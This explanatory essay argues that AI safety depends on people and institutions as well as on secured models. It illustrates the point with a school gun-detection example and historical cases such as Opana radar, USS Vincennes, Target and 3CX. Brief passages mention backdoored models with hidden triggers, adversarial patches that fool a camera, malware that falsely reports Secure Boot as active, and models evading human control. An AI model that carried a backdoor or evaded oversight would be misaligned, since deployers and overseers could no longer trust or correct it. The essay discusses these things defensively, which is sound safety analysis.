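# Socio-technical AI risk: why securing the model is not enough and how human interpretation shapes outcomes

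## What does it mean to call an AI system socio-technical?

A socio-technical system is a technology, the people who use it and the organisation around them, studied as one unit. British researchers coined the term while studying coal mines after the Second World War, and other scholars have since applied it to factories, cybersecurity, the electrical grid and Wikipedia. Calling an AI system socio-technical means claiming that its results, including any harm, depend on how the machine, its users and their institutions affect one another. If that is right, using a model can cause harm even when the model is accurate and secure against tampering.

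### Where the term came from

In the late 1940s coal was Britain's chief source of power, the government had just nationalised the mines, and output was not keeping pace with the new machinery. Miners were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. The Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research body in London, was looking for working practices that could raise productivity without much capital. Trist (1981) recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that the institute learned of one from Ken Bamforth, a former miner it was training for industrial fieldwork, after he revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire. The practice was in use at a seam called the Haighmoor.

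Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had taken charge of the whole cycle of getting coal. "Longwall" working, which came in with the machines, put much larger numbers of men on a face, gave each man a single task and left supervisors to hold the pieces together. At the Haighmoor, better roof control had made a shorter face possible, and the men had used the chance to revive the small group at a higher level of mechanisation. They swapped roles and shifts among themselves with very little supervision. Trist reports low absence, few accidents and high output there, though without figures, and the coal board's divisional management soon stopped the research. (Some recent papers on AI policy have a mine owner hiring the researchers to cure the trouble. By Trist's account the industry was already in public hands, and the miners and a local manager had found the remedy before any researcher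 arrived.)

Engineers at the time organised work around what the machinery seemed to require, and managers tried to make up for the effect on people afterwards with better pay or friendlier supervision. Trist proposed treating people and equipment as equally important, with output and job satisfaction depending on how well the two fit together.

Measurements came later, when Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the Durham coalfield in *Alternative Work Organizations*. The faces were in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of tasks. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and its own pay. On the other, 41 men formed a single team, shared their pay equally and rotated among tasks and shifts by their own rules. The conventional face reached 78 per cent of its estimated potential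 output, even after an allowance for its poorer haulage, while the single team reached 95 per cent. Absence was 20.0 per cent on the conventional face and 8.2 per cent in the single team.

The conventional face lost output because a quarter of all time there went on work that one group of miners had made for another. Cuttermen, who were paid by the yards they cut, did not mind leaving coal behind for others to dig out. Fillers, who shovelled the coal onto a conveyor, left an average of 11 per cent of it on the face, and the pullers, who moved the conveyor forward, had to clear it before they could start. Every group was doing more or less what its pay rewarded. The colliery's managers had noticed nothing wrong and recommended the seam to the researchers as "very normal".

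Two coal faces are limited evidence, and Trist and colleagues claim only that the comparison shows the direction of the effect, not its size. Pay and teamwork also changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. But both faces used the same machinery, which involved no computers or AI, and their results differed widely.

### The basic terms, on one example

Suppose a school installs cameras that flag a possible gun to a guard. The *model* is the trained component that turns an input (an image) into an output (an estimated probability that the image contains a gun). The *AI system* is the model together with its software, hardware, sensors and interface. Here, that includes the cameras, the program that sends an alert when the probability passes some level, and the screen where the alert appears. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) illustrates an AI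 system with a very similar chain, in which one step prepares the image and a deep-learning model then classifies it, giving a probability for each class. The guard is the *operator*, the person who receives the output and must judge it or act on it. The school is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the AI system to use. The *socio-technical system* consists of the AI system, the guard, the school and its rules.

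Writers disagree about what an AI system includes. The International AI Safety Report, a January 2025 survey by 96 experts, defines it as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects that this definition leaves out the user, and therefore remedies such as training requirements, protocols and bans. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use a still broader definition that includes review processes, incentives and political forces. The narrow definition is useful because it lets an investigator state plainly whether the camera or the guard's instructions need to change. It does no harm as long as nobody assumes that the AI system is all that needs examining.

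An alert is a *true positive* if the object it reports is really there, such as a pistol at the school gate, and a *false alarm* if it is not, as when the system mistakes an umbrella for a rifle. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are true positives. If the guard receives twenty alerts in a term and one shows a real gun, it is 5 per cent. A true positive does not always mean that someone is in danger, since a police officer visiting the school with a holstered pistol will also trigger one.

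Safety engineers distinguish between losses and hazards. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines an accident, or *loss*, as an undesired event such as death, injury or property damage, and a *hazard* as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The death of a pupil is a loss. It is a hazard if a gunman is in the corridor and the guard has not read the alert on their screen, or if armed police are heading towards a pupil with an umbrella. Either situation might end without injury. Engineers focus on hazards because once they have described a hazardous state, they can redesign the system to prevent it or at least recover from it.

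An engineer can test a *component-level property* on a single part, such as the model's accuracy on a stored set of photographs or a valid signature on the camera's firmware (its built-in software). An *emergent property* belongs to the whole arrangement, and inspecting one part will not reveal it. The time the school takes to respond to a real gun is emergent because it depends on the camera, the guard's attention, the rule about whom to telephone and whether that person picks up. Kroll and colleagues class safety as emergent but accept that component-level tests are necessary.

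### What the claim adds to more familiar ones

In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a 2024 brief from the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf call it a truism that technology affects society. They object to the picture behind it, in which technology and society are separate things that occasionally meet. In the school, the truism would cover the effect of cameras on pupils, who may feel watched. The socio-technical claim is about how well the cameras themselves perform. Nobody can tell whether an alert protects anyone without knowing what the guard sees and what the school has told the guard to do, just as nobody could have predicted the output of the Durham faces from the cutting machines alone.

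Calling an AI system socio-technical also means looking for the causes of a user's mistake in the user's situation, rather than simply blaming the user. A guard may follow a wrong alert, which is *over-reliance* (*automation bias* is the tendency to do so), or dismiss a correct one, which is *under-reliance*. Someone who looks only at the guard's mistake will retrain or replace the guard. Kroll and colleagues argue that investigators should generally assume that operators act in good faith and judge as well as they can on the information they have, and that many accidents happen while everything works as intended. On that assumption, investigators should examine the guard's situation, which might include a blurred image, a few seconds to decide and a standing order never to miss a gun. Dobbe argues that once developers know how an AI system tends to malfunction in use, they can foresee the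 resulting harm even where a lay user cannot, so the duty to prevent it belongs with those who build or deploy the system.

Assuming good faith is a rule for conducting an inquiry, and the assumption may be false in a given case. Some guards do fall asleep, but even then it is fair to ask why the school's protection depended on one guard staying awake.

Whether a school should film its pupils at all is a separate, ethical question, which would remain even if the camera and the guard never made a mistake. Chen and Metcalf insist that "sociotechnical" is not a placeholder for "ethical" or "good" and describe the approach as an empirical method for observing how technologies operate in context. Trist, who founded the term, also used it neutrally. He counted the German Panzer divisions of the Second World War as a socio-technical system and called them "formidably competent" in how they linked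 men and machines.

Ethics and socio-technical analysis overlap because many ethical judgments depend on facts about the whole system, including its people and institutions. In *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, Kudina and van de Poel (2024) discuss an algorithm that a government agency uses to find possible welfare fraud. Whether the agency is fair depends partly on the algorithm, but also on whether officials may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding unjust accusations, and whether citizens can appeal. What fairness requires is an ethical question, and the socio-technical claim is that auditing the algorithm alone cannot settle whether the agency meets that standard.

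### Is the word too loose to guide anyone?

The term "socio-technical" has spread quickly through AI policy since 2023, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology applied it to AI systems in general, and some of its supporters criticize how it is now used. Chen and Metcalf observe that some official documents never define it, while others define it as the interaction between technology and society, which they find accurate "if banal". They also describe a more cynical use, in which technologists apply the term to any social problem they want to treat as someone else's job.

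*The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance* (Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues, 2025) reaches the harsher conclusion that the terminology has become "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". Its literature search returned 1,525 articles, and it distinguishes three ways in which writers use the term. Some use it to make a technical product look legitimate or compliant, often by adding a checklist at the end of development. Others try to change how developers build and deploy AI, for instance by involving the people it will affect. A third group uses it to criticise the economic and political structures behind the technology. The findings are preliminary, as screening of the articles is still under way, and the paper does not count how many articles fall under each use, so it shows that the hollow use exists but not how common it is.

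The phrase "socio-technical alignment" has at least three meanings. Flehmig and colleagues use it for the degree of fit between an AI system, its human operators and the organisation's processes. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) uses it for specifying and evaluating socially desirable behaviour by AI, such as fairness and respect. In *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026), it means bringing whole socio-technical systems into line with collective welfare. A school that asked for a "socio-technically aligned" gun-detection camera could therefore receive a training course for guards, a model that behaves more fairly and respectfully, or a public consultation. *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024) uses "sociotechnical dogmatism" for the belief that only better technology can cure society's imperfections, which is close to the opposite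 of what Trist meant by "socio-technical".

The complaint fairly describes how people use the word, but the idea is not empty. One version of it tells an analyst to name the parts, the interactions between them, and the loss. Kudina and van de Poel, who acknowledge that different fields understand the term differently, list the parts as technologies, human agents and institutions, by which they mean formal or informal rules, not organisations. For AI they add artificial agents, which adapt to their surroundings without intentions of their own, and the technical rules that govern how such agents interact. A companion sheet to Chen and Metcalf's brief, from Data & Society (2024), directs policymakers to the human side of such a list, including decision-making hierarchies and the way people communicate at work. Thomas (2019), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out a safety engineering method that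 starts with the losses rather than the parts. The analyst first writes down the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system, then maps who or what controls what, and then asks which actions would create a hazard if taken, omitted or taken at the wrong time.

For the school, the parts are the AI system, the guard, the head teacher, the police and the *referral threshold*, the rule that says how serious a flagged case must be before the guard passes it on. The interactions are the alert to the guard and the guard's call to the police. One loss is an injury to a pupil whom armed officers have mistaken for a gunman. Defining these makes the claim testable. The claim implies that changing the referral threshold, or what the guard tells the police, will alter how often pupils come to harm, even if the model stays the same. If no such change ever made a difference, the socio-technical description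 of the school would add nothing. The Durham study also varied the organisation while keeping the machinery constant.

How wide to draw the boundary is a matter of judgement. The founders worried about this early. Trist notes that his colleague Fred Emery wanted to reserve the term for organisations that depend directly on material equipment for their output, since not every social system is socio-technical. Kroll and colleagues include political and economic forces in their definition, which could keep an analyst listing parts indefinitely. To limit this, they suggest including only as much of a system's development, operation and management as the analyst needs to trace how it could lead to the losses already defined. The boundary then depends heavily on who lists the losses. A school that lists only a missed gun will tell its guard to pass on every alert, but if it also lists an armed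 confrontation with an unarmed pupil, it has a reason to let the guard wait and look again.

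## Why is securing the model, code and firmware not enough?

Technical security stops attackers from reading, altering or disabling a computer system. It cannot help when the guard at the school dismisses a correct alert, because nobody has attacked anything. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for the operators of dams, water plants and similar infrastructure. It distinguishes security, which means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, from safety, which concerns physical equipment that can harm people or property.

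### What technical security covers

Developers can sign a model much as they sign other software. A hash function produces a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if any part of the file changes, and the developers sign that fingerprint with a private key. Before loading the model, the deployer computes the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, presents signing as a way to verify a model's origin and authenticity. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a project that also records each signing in a public log. The team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it, as OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, points out. Someone therefore has plenty of opportunity to swap the file between training and deployment.

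A signature exposes the swap, but it does not show that the file was good when the developer signed it. A bad product still gets a valid signature when attackers poison the training data, when they get into the developer's build process, as they did at the telephone software company 3CX in 2023, or when the developer makes an honest mistake. Kroll and colleagues give an example that did not involve AI, a badly formatted update to a popular security scanner that crashed computers around the world in 2024 and disrupted transport and finance. The update came from the real vendor, so checking its origin would not have caught the problem.

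Firmware starts before the operating system and any antivirus program, so malware that gets in at that stage can hide from everything that loads later. Secure Boot, which is standard on most modern computers, guards against this by checking start-up software against two lists. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) explains that software runs only if it is on the allow list and not on the deny list. On the computer behind the school's cameras, Secure Boot would stop an intruder from hiding a program underneath the gun-detection software, but it would not stop the school from mounting a camera behind a pillar or leaving the alert screen in an empty office.

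A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has copied the model. Encryption and access controls keep out thieves, who could otherwise study a stolen copy at leisure to find inputs that it gets wrong. These controls don't stop authorised users from misunderstanding the model's output.

Attackers can also change the model's input rather than the model itself, for instance by putting a printed pattern on a gun so that the camera misses it. Developers look for such weaknesses by testing the model on manipulated inputs, and often retrain it on those that cause errors. But a guard can also misjudge an ordinary photograph, and some defences may make that more likely. AFCEA's *Securing Machine Learning Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, an opinion article by the policy researcher Morgan Livingston, gives the example of differential privacy, which adds random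 noise to protect the training data. The noise makes predictions less certain and harder for users to interpret.

All of these protections depend on people to set them up and maintain them. Some manufacturers shipped computers with test certificates still installed, a mistake known as PKFail. Test keys had leaked in the past, so attackers could bypass Secure Boot on those machines. The NSA also warns that administrators may assume Secure Boot is on because disk encryption is on, although the two are independent. Livingston cites a 2020 audit of AI systems at the US Department of Defense, which found that the department and its contractors had not fully implemented the required security controls.

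### The argument

The case against relying on technical security alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an output leads to a loss depends on what someone does with it.
2. What they do depends on the people involved, their procedures and their incentives.
3. A loss can occur while every component meets its specification.
4. Therefore, assurance of the components cannot establish that the whole system is safe.

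Kroll and colleagues base this conclusion on the history of industrial accidents, drawing on the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies the safety of complex systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by considering misuse.

### Outputs and their use

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, just as an ordinary work email might. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could only be sure that a model never wrote phishing emails by stopping it from writing emails at all. Disinformation works similarly, since a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading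 context afterwards.

Some outputs are exceptions because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They originally included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the subject has consented. The premise also fails when an AI system acts on its own output without a person in between.

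The phishing argument depends on the model having little context. An AI agent with access to a user's files and accounts has more context than a model that receives a single request, and it might detect a fraud in progress. But an attacker can still split the fraud into innocent-looking tasks and give the agent one at a time.

The premise is easier to defend for the school, because an alert on a screen doesn't injure or protect anyone until somebody responds to it. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not make this case. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also exclude over-reliance on flawed models, where they agree that studying the model makes sense. The rest of the argument needs support from other sources.

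### People, procedures and incentives

Security guidance from CISA and its partners lists human problems alongside hacking. Staff may misinterpret an AI output and take the wrong action. False alarms distract them and can lead to further mistakes. If they rely on the AI too heavily, they may miss whatever it misses and forget how to run the equipment by hand. These are experts' concerns, and the guidance does not measure how often they occur. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) go further and argue that the most consequential weaknesses of AI in critical infrastructure come less from outright malfunction than from socio-technical design and interaction, though they do not support that ranking with a count of incidents.

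Incentives matter too, because they determine what an organisation asks a model to do. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, gives the example of social media recommendation systems, which are technically sound and hold users' attention, as their owners want. Terren attributes the resulting polarisation and misinformation to the platforms' incentives. A second example, a hiring tool that marked candidates down for attending women's colleges, is less convincing. Terren calls the tool technically compliant, but it had learned the bias from past hiring decisions, and a better test of the model would probably have exposed it.

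Experience with older technology suggests that an organisation cannot remove human uncertainty by writing a procedure for every case. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) report in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that operators almost never follow written instructions exactly, even in nuclear power plants, and that their departures often look rational given the workload and time available. Following instructions is not always safe either. Operators contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, by following their training, and in many cases operators have prevented an accident by ignoring the prescribed procedure. Even with an excellent manual, the school may still not know what the guard will do, or whether following the manual will turn out well.

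### Losses without a faulty part

In Dulac and colleagues' account of how NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, the landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software engineers had worked from information that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines early and the lander crashed. No AI was involved, and the legs and the software had both performed as specified.

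The specification was wrong, and a better one would have made the software ignore the signal high above the ground. But testing the software against the specification it had could not have revealed the mistake. Somebody needed to think about the legs and the software together to find it.

Kroll and colleagues also cite the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, where they say the investigation found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure. This example is less clear-cut than the lander, because they also say the Soviet nuclear industry had been ignoring design flaws in its haste to build reactors, and a reactor with a flawed design meets its specification only in a limited sense.

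In their healthcare example, a machine learning model helped allocate extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill each patient was. Because of structural inequalities, far less is spent on healthcare for Black patients than for white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers overlooked this problem even though they were explicitly concerned about bias. Checking how accurately the model predicted costs would not have helped, because a model that predicted them perfectly would have reproduced the whole spending gap.

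A good record in one setting is also weak evidence about another. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX, it argued to regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. The version on the MAX differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. (The subsystem was conventional automation, not AI.)

### What follows about safety

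Dulac and colleagues point out that because safety is an emergent property, engineers can test how reliable a valve is but cannot tell from the valve whether the plant is safe. By the same reasoning, Kroll and colleagues treat a model's scores on fairness or alignment benchmarks, and its resistance to manipulated inputs, as facts about a component. They apply this even to a large general-purpose model, which they say merely combines many components, inputs and human judgements in one part.

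*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Cullen is right about where to intervene, and retraining the model to distinguish umbrellas from rifles could well be the best thing the school can do. But the argument above is about evidence of safety. To find out whether its pupils are any safer, the school would still have to examine the camera, the guard and the police together.

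Some safety questions about a model make sense before anyone has chosen a use for it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call these "upstream" and give as examples whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. "Downstream" safety concerns a particular context of use, such as the roads, speed limits and weather that a self-driving car will meet. Upstream results can be alarming enough to rule out deploying a model at all, but they cannot show that it is safe for every use, because the downstream questions still have to be answered for each one.

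Component tests can therefore reveal dangers, but passing them does not show that the system is safe. Kroll and colleagues hold that even when organisations study the whole system, they can reduce risk but never eliminate it.

### The chain in numbers

A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much the human steps can matter. Suppose someone brings a gun to the school gate. The camera detects it with probability 0.99. The guard notices the alert with probability 0.95, believes it with probability 0.80, and gets help in time with probability 0.90. The school responds successfully only if all four happen, so the probability of success is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 68 per cent.

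| Illustrative case | Detects | Notices | Believes | Acts in time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 67.7% |
| Better camera | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 68.3% |
| Guard believes more real alerts | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 80.4% |

With the starting figures, about 323 of every 1,000 such incidents would end in failure. The camera would miss 10 guns, the guard would overlook about 50 alerts and disbelieve another 188, and in 75 cases help would come too late. Even a perfect camera would raise the success rate only to 68.4 per cent. With other figures the priority would change. For example, a school whose camera missed four guns in ten should start with the camera.

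The calculation covers only real guns. A head teacher could raise the guard's belief to 0.95 by ordering the guard to believe every alert, but armed police would then also respond when the system mistook an umbrella for a gun. The improvement in the table is useful only if the guard gets better at telling true positives from false alarms.

A more serious difficulty is that the four figures are not independent. They can still be multiplied if each is conditional on the steps before it, so that 0.80 is the share of alerts the guard believes among those the camera raised correctly and the guard noticed. But it is a mistake to assume that improving one figure will leave the others unchanged.

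People pay less attention to a machine when they rarely have to intervene. Kroll and colleagues say that humans generally make poor backups for automation because they grow complacent and lose track of the situation when they are not in control. They cite the Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018, when neither the automated system nor the safety driver prevented the collision. In the school, if a better camera raised detection to 0.999 but made the guard less watchful, so that the guard's chance of noticing fell from 0.95 to 0.94, the whole benefit of the better camera would disappear.

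If the new camera raises fewer false alarms, the guard may come to believe its alerts more often, and the school would then gain more than the table predicts. But if the school gets its extra detections by setting the old camera to send alerts at a lower probability, the guard will get more alerts about umbrellas and may start to dismiss alerts about real guns too.

Some conditions affect the camera and the guard at once. The guns that only a better camera can detect are likely to be half hidden or in poor light, and the guard has to judge the same poor image. If two guards each independently disbelieved 20 per cent of real alerts, both would disbelieve only 4 per cent. But guards looking at the same blurred picture will tend to make the same mistake, so adding a second guard would help less than this calculation implies. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in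 all three engines because the mechanics had left the same seals out of each one. Kroll and colleagues criticise the practice in risk assessment of multiplying small failure probabilities, often supplied by a component's manufacturer, and treating the tiny result as a reason to stop worrying.

### Why technical security is still necessary

An attacker who tampers with the camera's model can reduce the probability of detection to zero, which makes the probability of success zero however good the guard is. The attacker could also make the system report guns that are not there, which could bring armed police to the school. A careful guard might catch a false report by looking at the picture, but not if the attacker also controls the picture.

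Testing the camera before term starts may not reveal the tampering. Sharma and Pursiainen describe models with hidden backdoors, which appear to work normally until a trigger activates them. Attackers can also corrupt the security indicators. The NSA describes malware called BlackLotus that disabled Secure Boot's protection partway through start-up. Infected computers still reported that Secure Boot was active and enforcing, so an administrator who checked would have been misled.

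Attackers may also have very capable AI models to help them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued for using tests this way, to give defenders time to prepare for what attackers will be able to do.

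All of this is compatible with the systems view of safety. Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* defines a loss to include intentional harm as well as accidents. A school that follows this definition will treat a hacked camera and a disbelieved alert as two ways the same injury can happen, and will have to divide its money between them.

Repairing a compromised model is also partly an organisational problem. After an attacker has poisoned the training data, somebody must gather and check new data and retrain the model, and Livingston notes that the expense discourages organisations from doing so. Until the school's supplier retrains the model, somebody has to tell the guard that the supplier knows the camera he or she is using is unreliable.

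## How have operators misread correct warnings?

In the school calculation, which used invented figures, most failures came after the camera had worked correctly. In the four real accidents and attacks below, a machine also gave correct information and people misread it. Only the most recent, a 2023 attack on customers of the telephone software company 3CX, may have involved AI. The others involved a wartime radar, a naval combat system from the 1980s and conventional security software.

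### Opana Point, 1941

The radar station at Opana, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, was due to close at 7 a.m. on 7 December 1941. Private Joseph Lockard and a newer colleague, Private Elliott, kept it running because their truck to breakfast had not come. At about 7:02 they saw an echo 136 miles away, so large that Lockard suspected a fault in the equipment. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard*, he recalled checking the set, finding nothing wrong and deciding that the echo must be a flight of some sort.

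Lockard and Elliott telephoned the information centre, which plotted radar reports, but most of the staff had gone to breakfast. The switchboard operator broke regulations by leaving his post to look for an officer. Lockard gave the officer the echo's direction and distance and told him that it looked like an unusually large number of planes. The officer replied, more or less, that it was all right. Lockard and Elliott argued as far as they thought "reasonably safe", then went on tracking the planes until interference from the mountains hid them about 20 miles out.

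The officer was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on his second shift at the centre. In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, given a few weeks after the attack, he said he had had very little idea of his duties. On his way to work he had heard a local radio station playing through the night. According to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, a friend in the bomber force had told him that the station played Hawaiian music without interruption to guide in bombers from the American mainland. Tyler therefore suspected that the planes were American B-17s. He told the radar operator not to worry and told nobody else about the planes.

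Tyler's guess was sensible. A flight of B-17s was due that morning and arrived during the attack. The Japanese planes came in on almost the same course, according to a summary of Tyler's oral history on WW2Online. The radar could show that aircraft were coming but not whose they were. The only clue against his guess was the size of the echo, but he had never seen a radar scope, so he had little to compare it with.

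The bombing began at 7:55. It caused more than 2,400 American casualties and destroyed or badly damaged 188 aircraft and eight battleships, according to *Radar plot from Station Opana, Pearl Harbor, Hawaii* on DocsTeach, the National Archives' teaching site. Tyler thought the call had come at about 7:20, which would have left 35 minutes to prepare, but Lockard placed it a few minutes after seven. It is hard to say how much a warning would have saved, since Tyler agreed with his questioners that nothing had been ready that morning. Daniel Martinez, a historian at the National Park Service, told the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2010) that the official inquiries did not find Tyler at fault.

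### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their course, speed and altitude. It did not use AI in today's sense, and the crew had to decide what kind of aircraft they were looking at. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. Shortly before the captain fired, however, crew members told him that it was descending towards the ship.

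The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military planes shared. The airliner took off from there 27 minutes late, flew towards the ship and did not answer its radio warnings.

The crew's first mistake was to misidentify the plane. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code, and an operator on the Vincennes saw a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The ship's computers had recorded only an ordinary code that any aircraft can send. Investigators concluded that the operator had left his equipment set to receive replies from the area around the airfield after the airliner had flown on, so he may have picked up a military plane on the ground.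 He announced an F-14. Another crew member jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it, but the crew kept the F-14 label.

The second mistake concerned altitude. According to the tapes, the plane was climbing, from about 11,200 feet at 16 nautical miles away to 12,000 feet at 14 miles and nearly 12,400 feet at 12 miles. Over roughly this stretch, the tactical information coordinator, who kept the ship's commanders informed over an internal voice circuit, began to report that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air warfare had the same figures on his console but passed the report on without looking at them. He later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. The captain was concentrating on the boats, and the large screens he was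 watching could not show altitude in real time.

The reason the coordinator said what he did is still uncertain. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, also considered a simpler explanation. The coordinator might have read out only the plane's range, which was falling, and his listeners might have mistaken it for the altitude, or he might have confused the two figures himself.

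*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) presents the Aegis case as an example of harm caused by a bias against automation. The crew did act against what the system showed, but the adviser's account suggests that he trusted his colleagues rather than that he distrusted Aegis. The F-14 label came from too much faith in a single electronic reading.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive. He pointed out, in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, that it came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain fired, when the captain already had permission to fire. Fogarty thought the captain might not have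 fired if he had relied solely on the ship's computers. All three officers belonged to the armed forces whose conduct was in question, and all three cleared the captain, so their verdict on blame deserves some caution. Their finding that the tapes contradicted the crew is easier to trust, because it embarrassed the Navy.

A second American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same plane. Its captain saw the plane at about 11,000 feet and judged it no threat to his ship, partly because it would not pass close by. Two of his crew had decided it was a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. One of them recalled telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it.

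### Target, 2013

In November 2013 criminals broke into the network of Target, an American retail chain, apparently with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put one program on the checkout terminals to copy customers' card details and another on a server to send them out. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) is the fullest official account of what happened next. The committee's majority staff wrote it from press reports and published expert analyses before Target had finished its own forensic examination.

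According to the staff, detection software from the security company FireEye raised an urgent alert every time the attackers installed a version of the second program. The first alerts came on 30 November and more followed around 2 December. Symantec's antivirus software had already detected malicious behaviour on the same server. FireEye's software had also reportedly identified the outside servers that would receive the stolen data. The staff do not describe either product as using AI.

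The first FireEye alerts came about two days before any data left the network, so Target had time to act. *Target says it ignored early signs of data breach* (2014) cites a media report that Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alerts to the head office team in Minneapolis. Target said its security team had judged that the activity "did not warrant immediate follow-up". The team had also not let the FireEye software delete malware automatically.

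It is much less clear what the analysts in Minneapolis were thinking. The Senate staff note that FireEye had labelled the threat only "malware.binary", and they speculate that Target's team could have taken it for a false alarm if the system went off often. They give no figure for how often it did. In Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*, Target spokeswoman Molly Snyder said that the company logged a vast number of technical events each week and that only a small amount of the intruders' activity had reached the team. Target had also passed an audit against the payment card industry's security standard that September, which may have made a serious intrusion seem less likely.

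Several headlines said Target had ignored the alerts. Snyder said the team had evaluated them and acted, though she did not say what it had done. If her account is right, the analysts saw the alerts but misjudged them, and more prominent alerts might not have helped.

The attackers spent two weeks copying data out of Target's systems. Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December. The attackers had taken details of 40 million payment cards and personal information on as many as 70 million customers. Target reported $61 million in related expenses for the quarter, according to the E-Commerce Times, and faced more than 80 lawsuits.

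### 3CX, 2023

More than 600,000 organisations and other customers were using 3CX's internet telephone software when attackers put malware into its desktop application. The security company SentinelOne (2023) reported that the attackers had signed the altered program with a code-signing certificate. Checking the program's signature would therefore not have revealed the malware. Sophos' *3CX desktop application attack* (2023) describes signed malicious versions for both Windows and Mac.

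SentinelOne's security software, which runs on customers' machines, flagged the application anyway. The company advertises this software as AI-based, so 3CX is the only one of the four cases in which AI may have given the warning, though the advertising does not prove that an AI component raised this alert.

On 22 March, a customer asked on 3CX's public forum whether anyone else had seen other antivirus products flag the company's app. According to Goodin's (2023) Ars Technica article, *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, the support team knew about the alerts and 3CX did nothing for a week.

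Nick Galea, the chief executive, disputed that. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reproduces his remarks to The Register. He said that 3CX had checked the application on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products, and that the scan had found no threat. The company therefore took SentinelOne's alert for a false positive, which he called "not unusual" for internet telephone software. It checked again a few days later and got the same result. Galea said 3CX realised the extent of the attack only when CrowdStrike, another security firm, supplied the full details.

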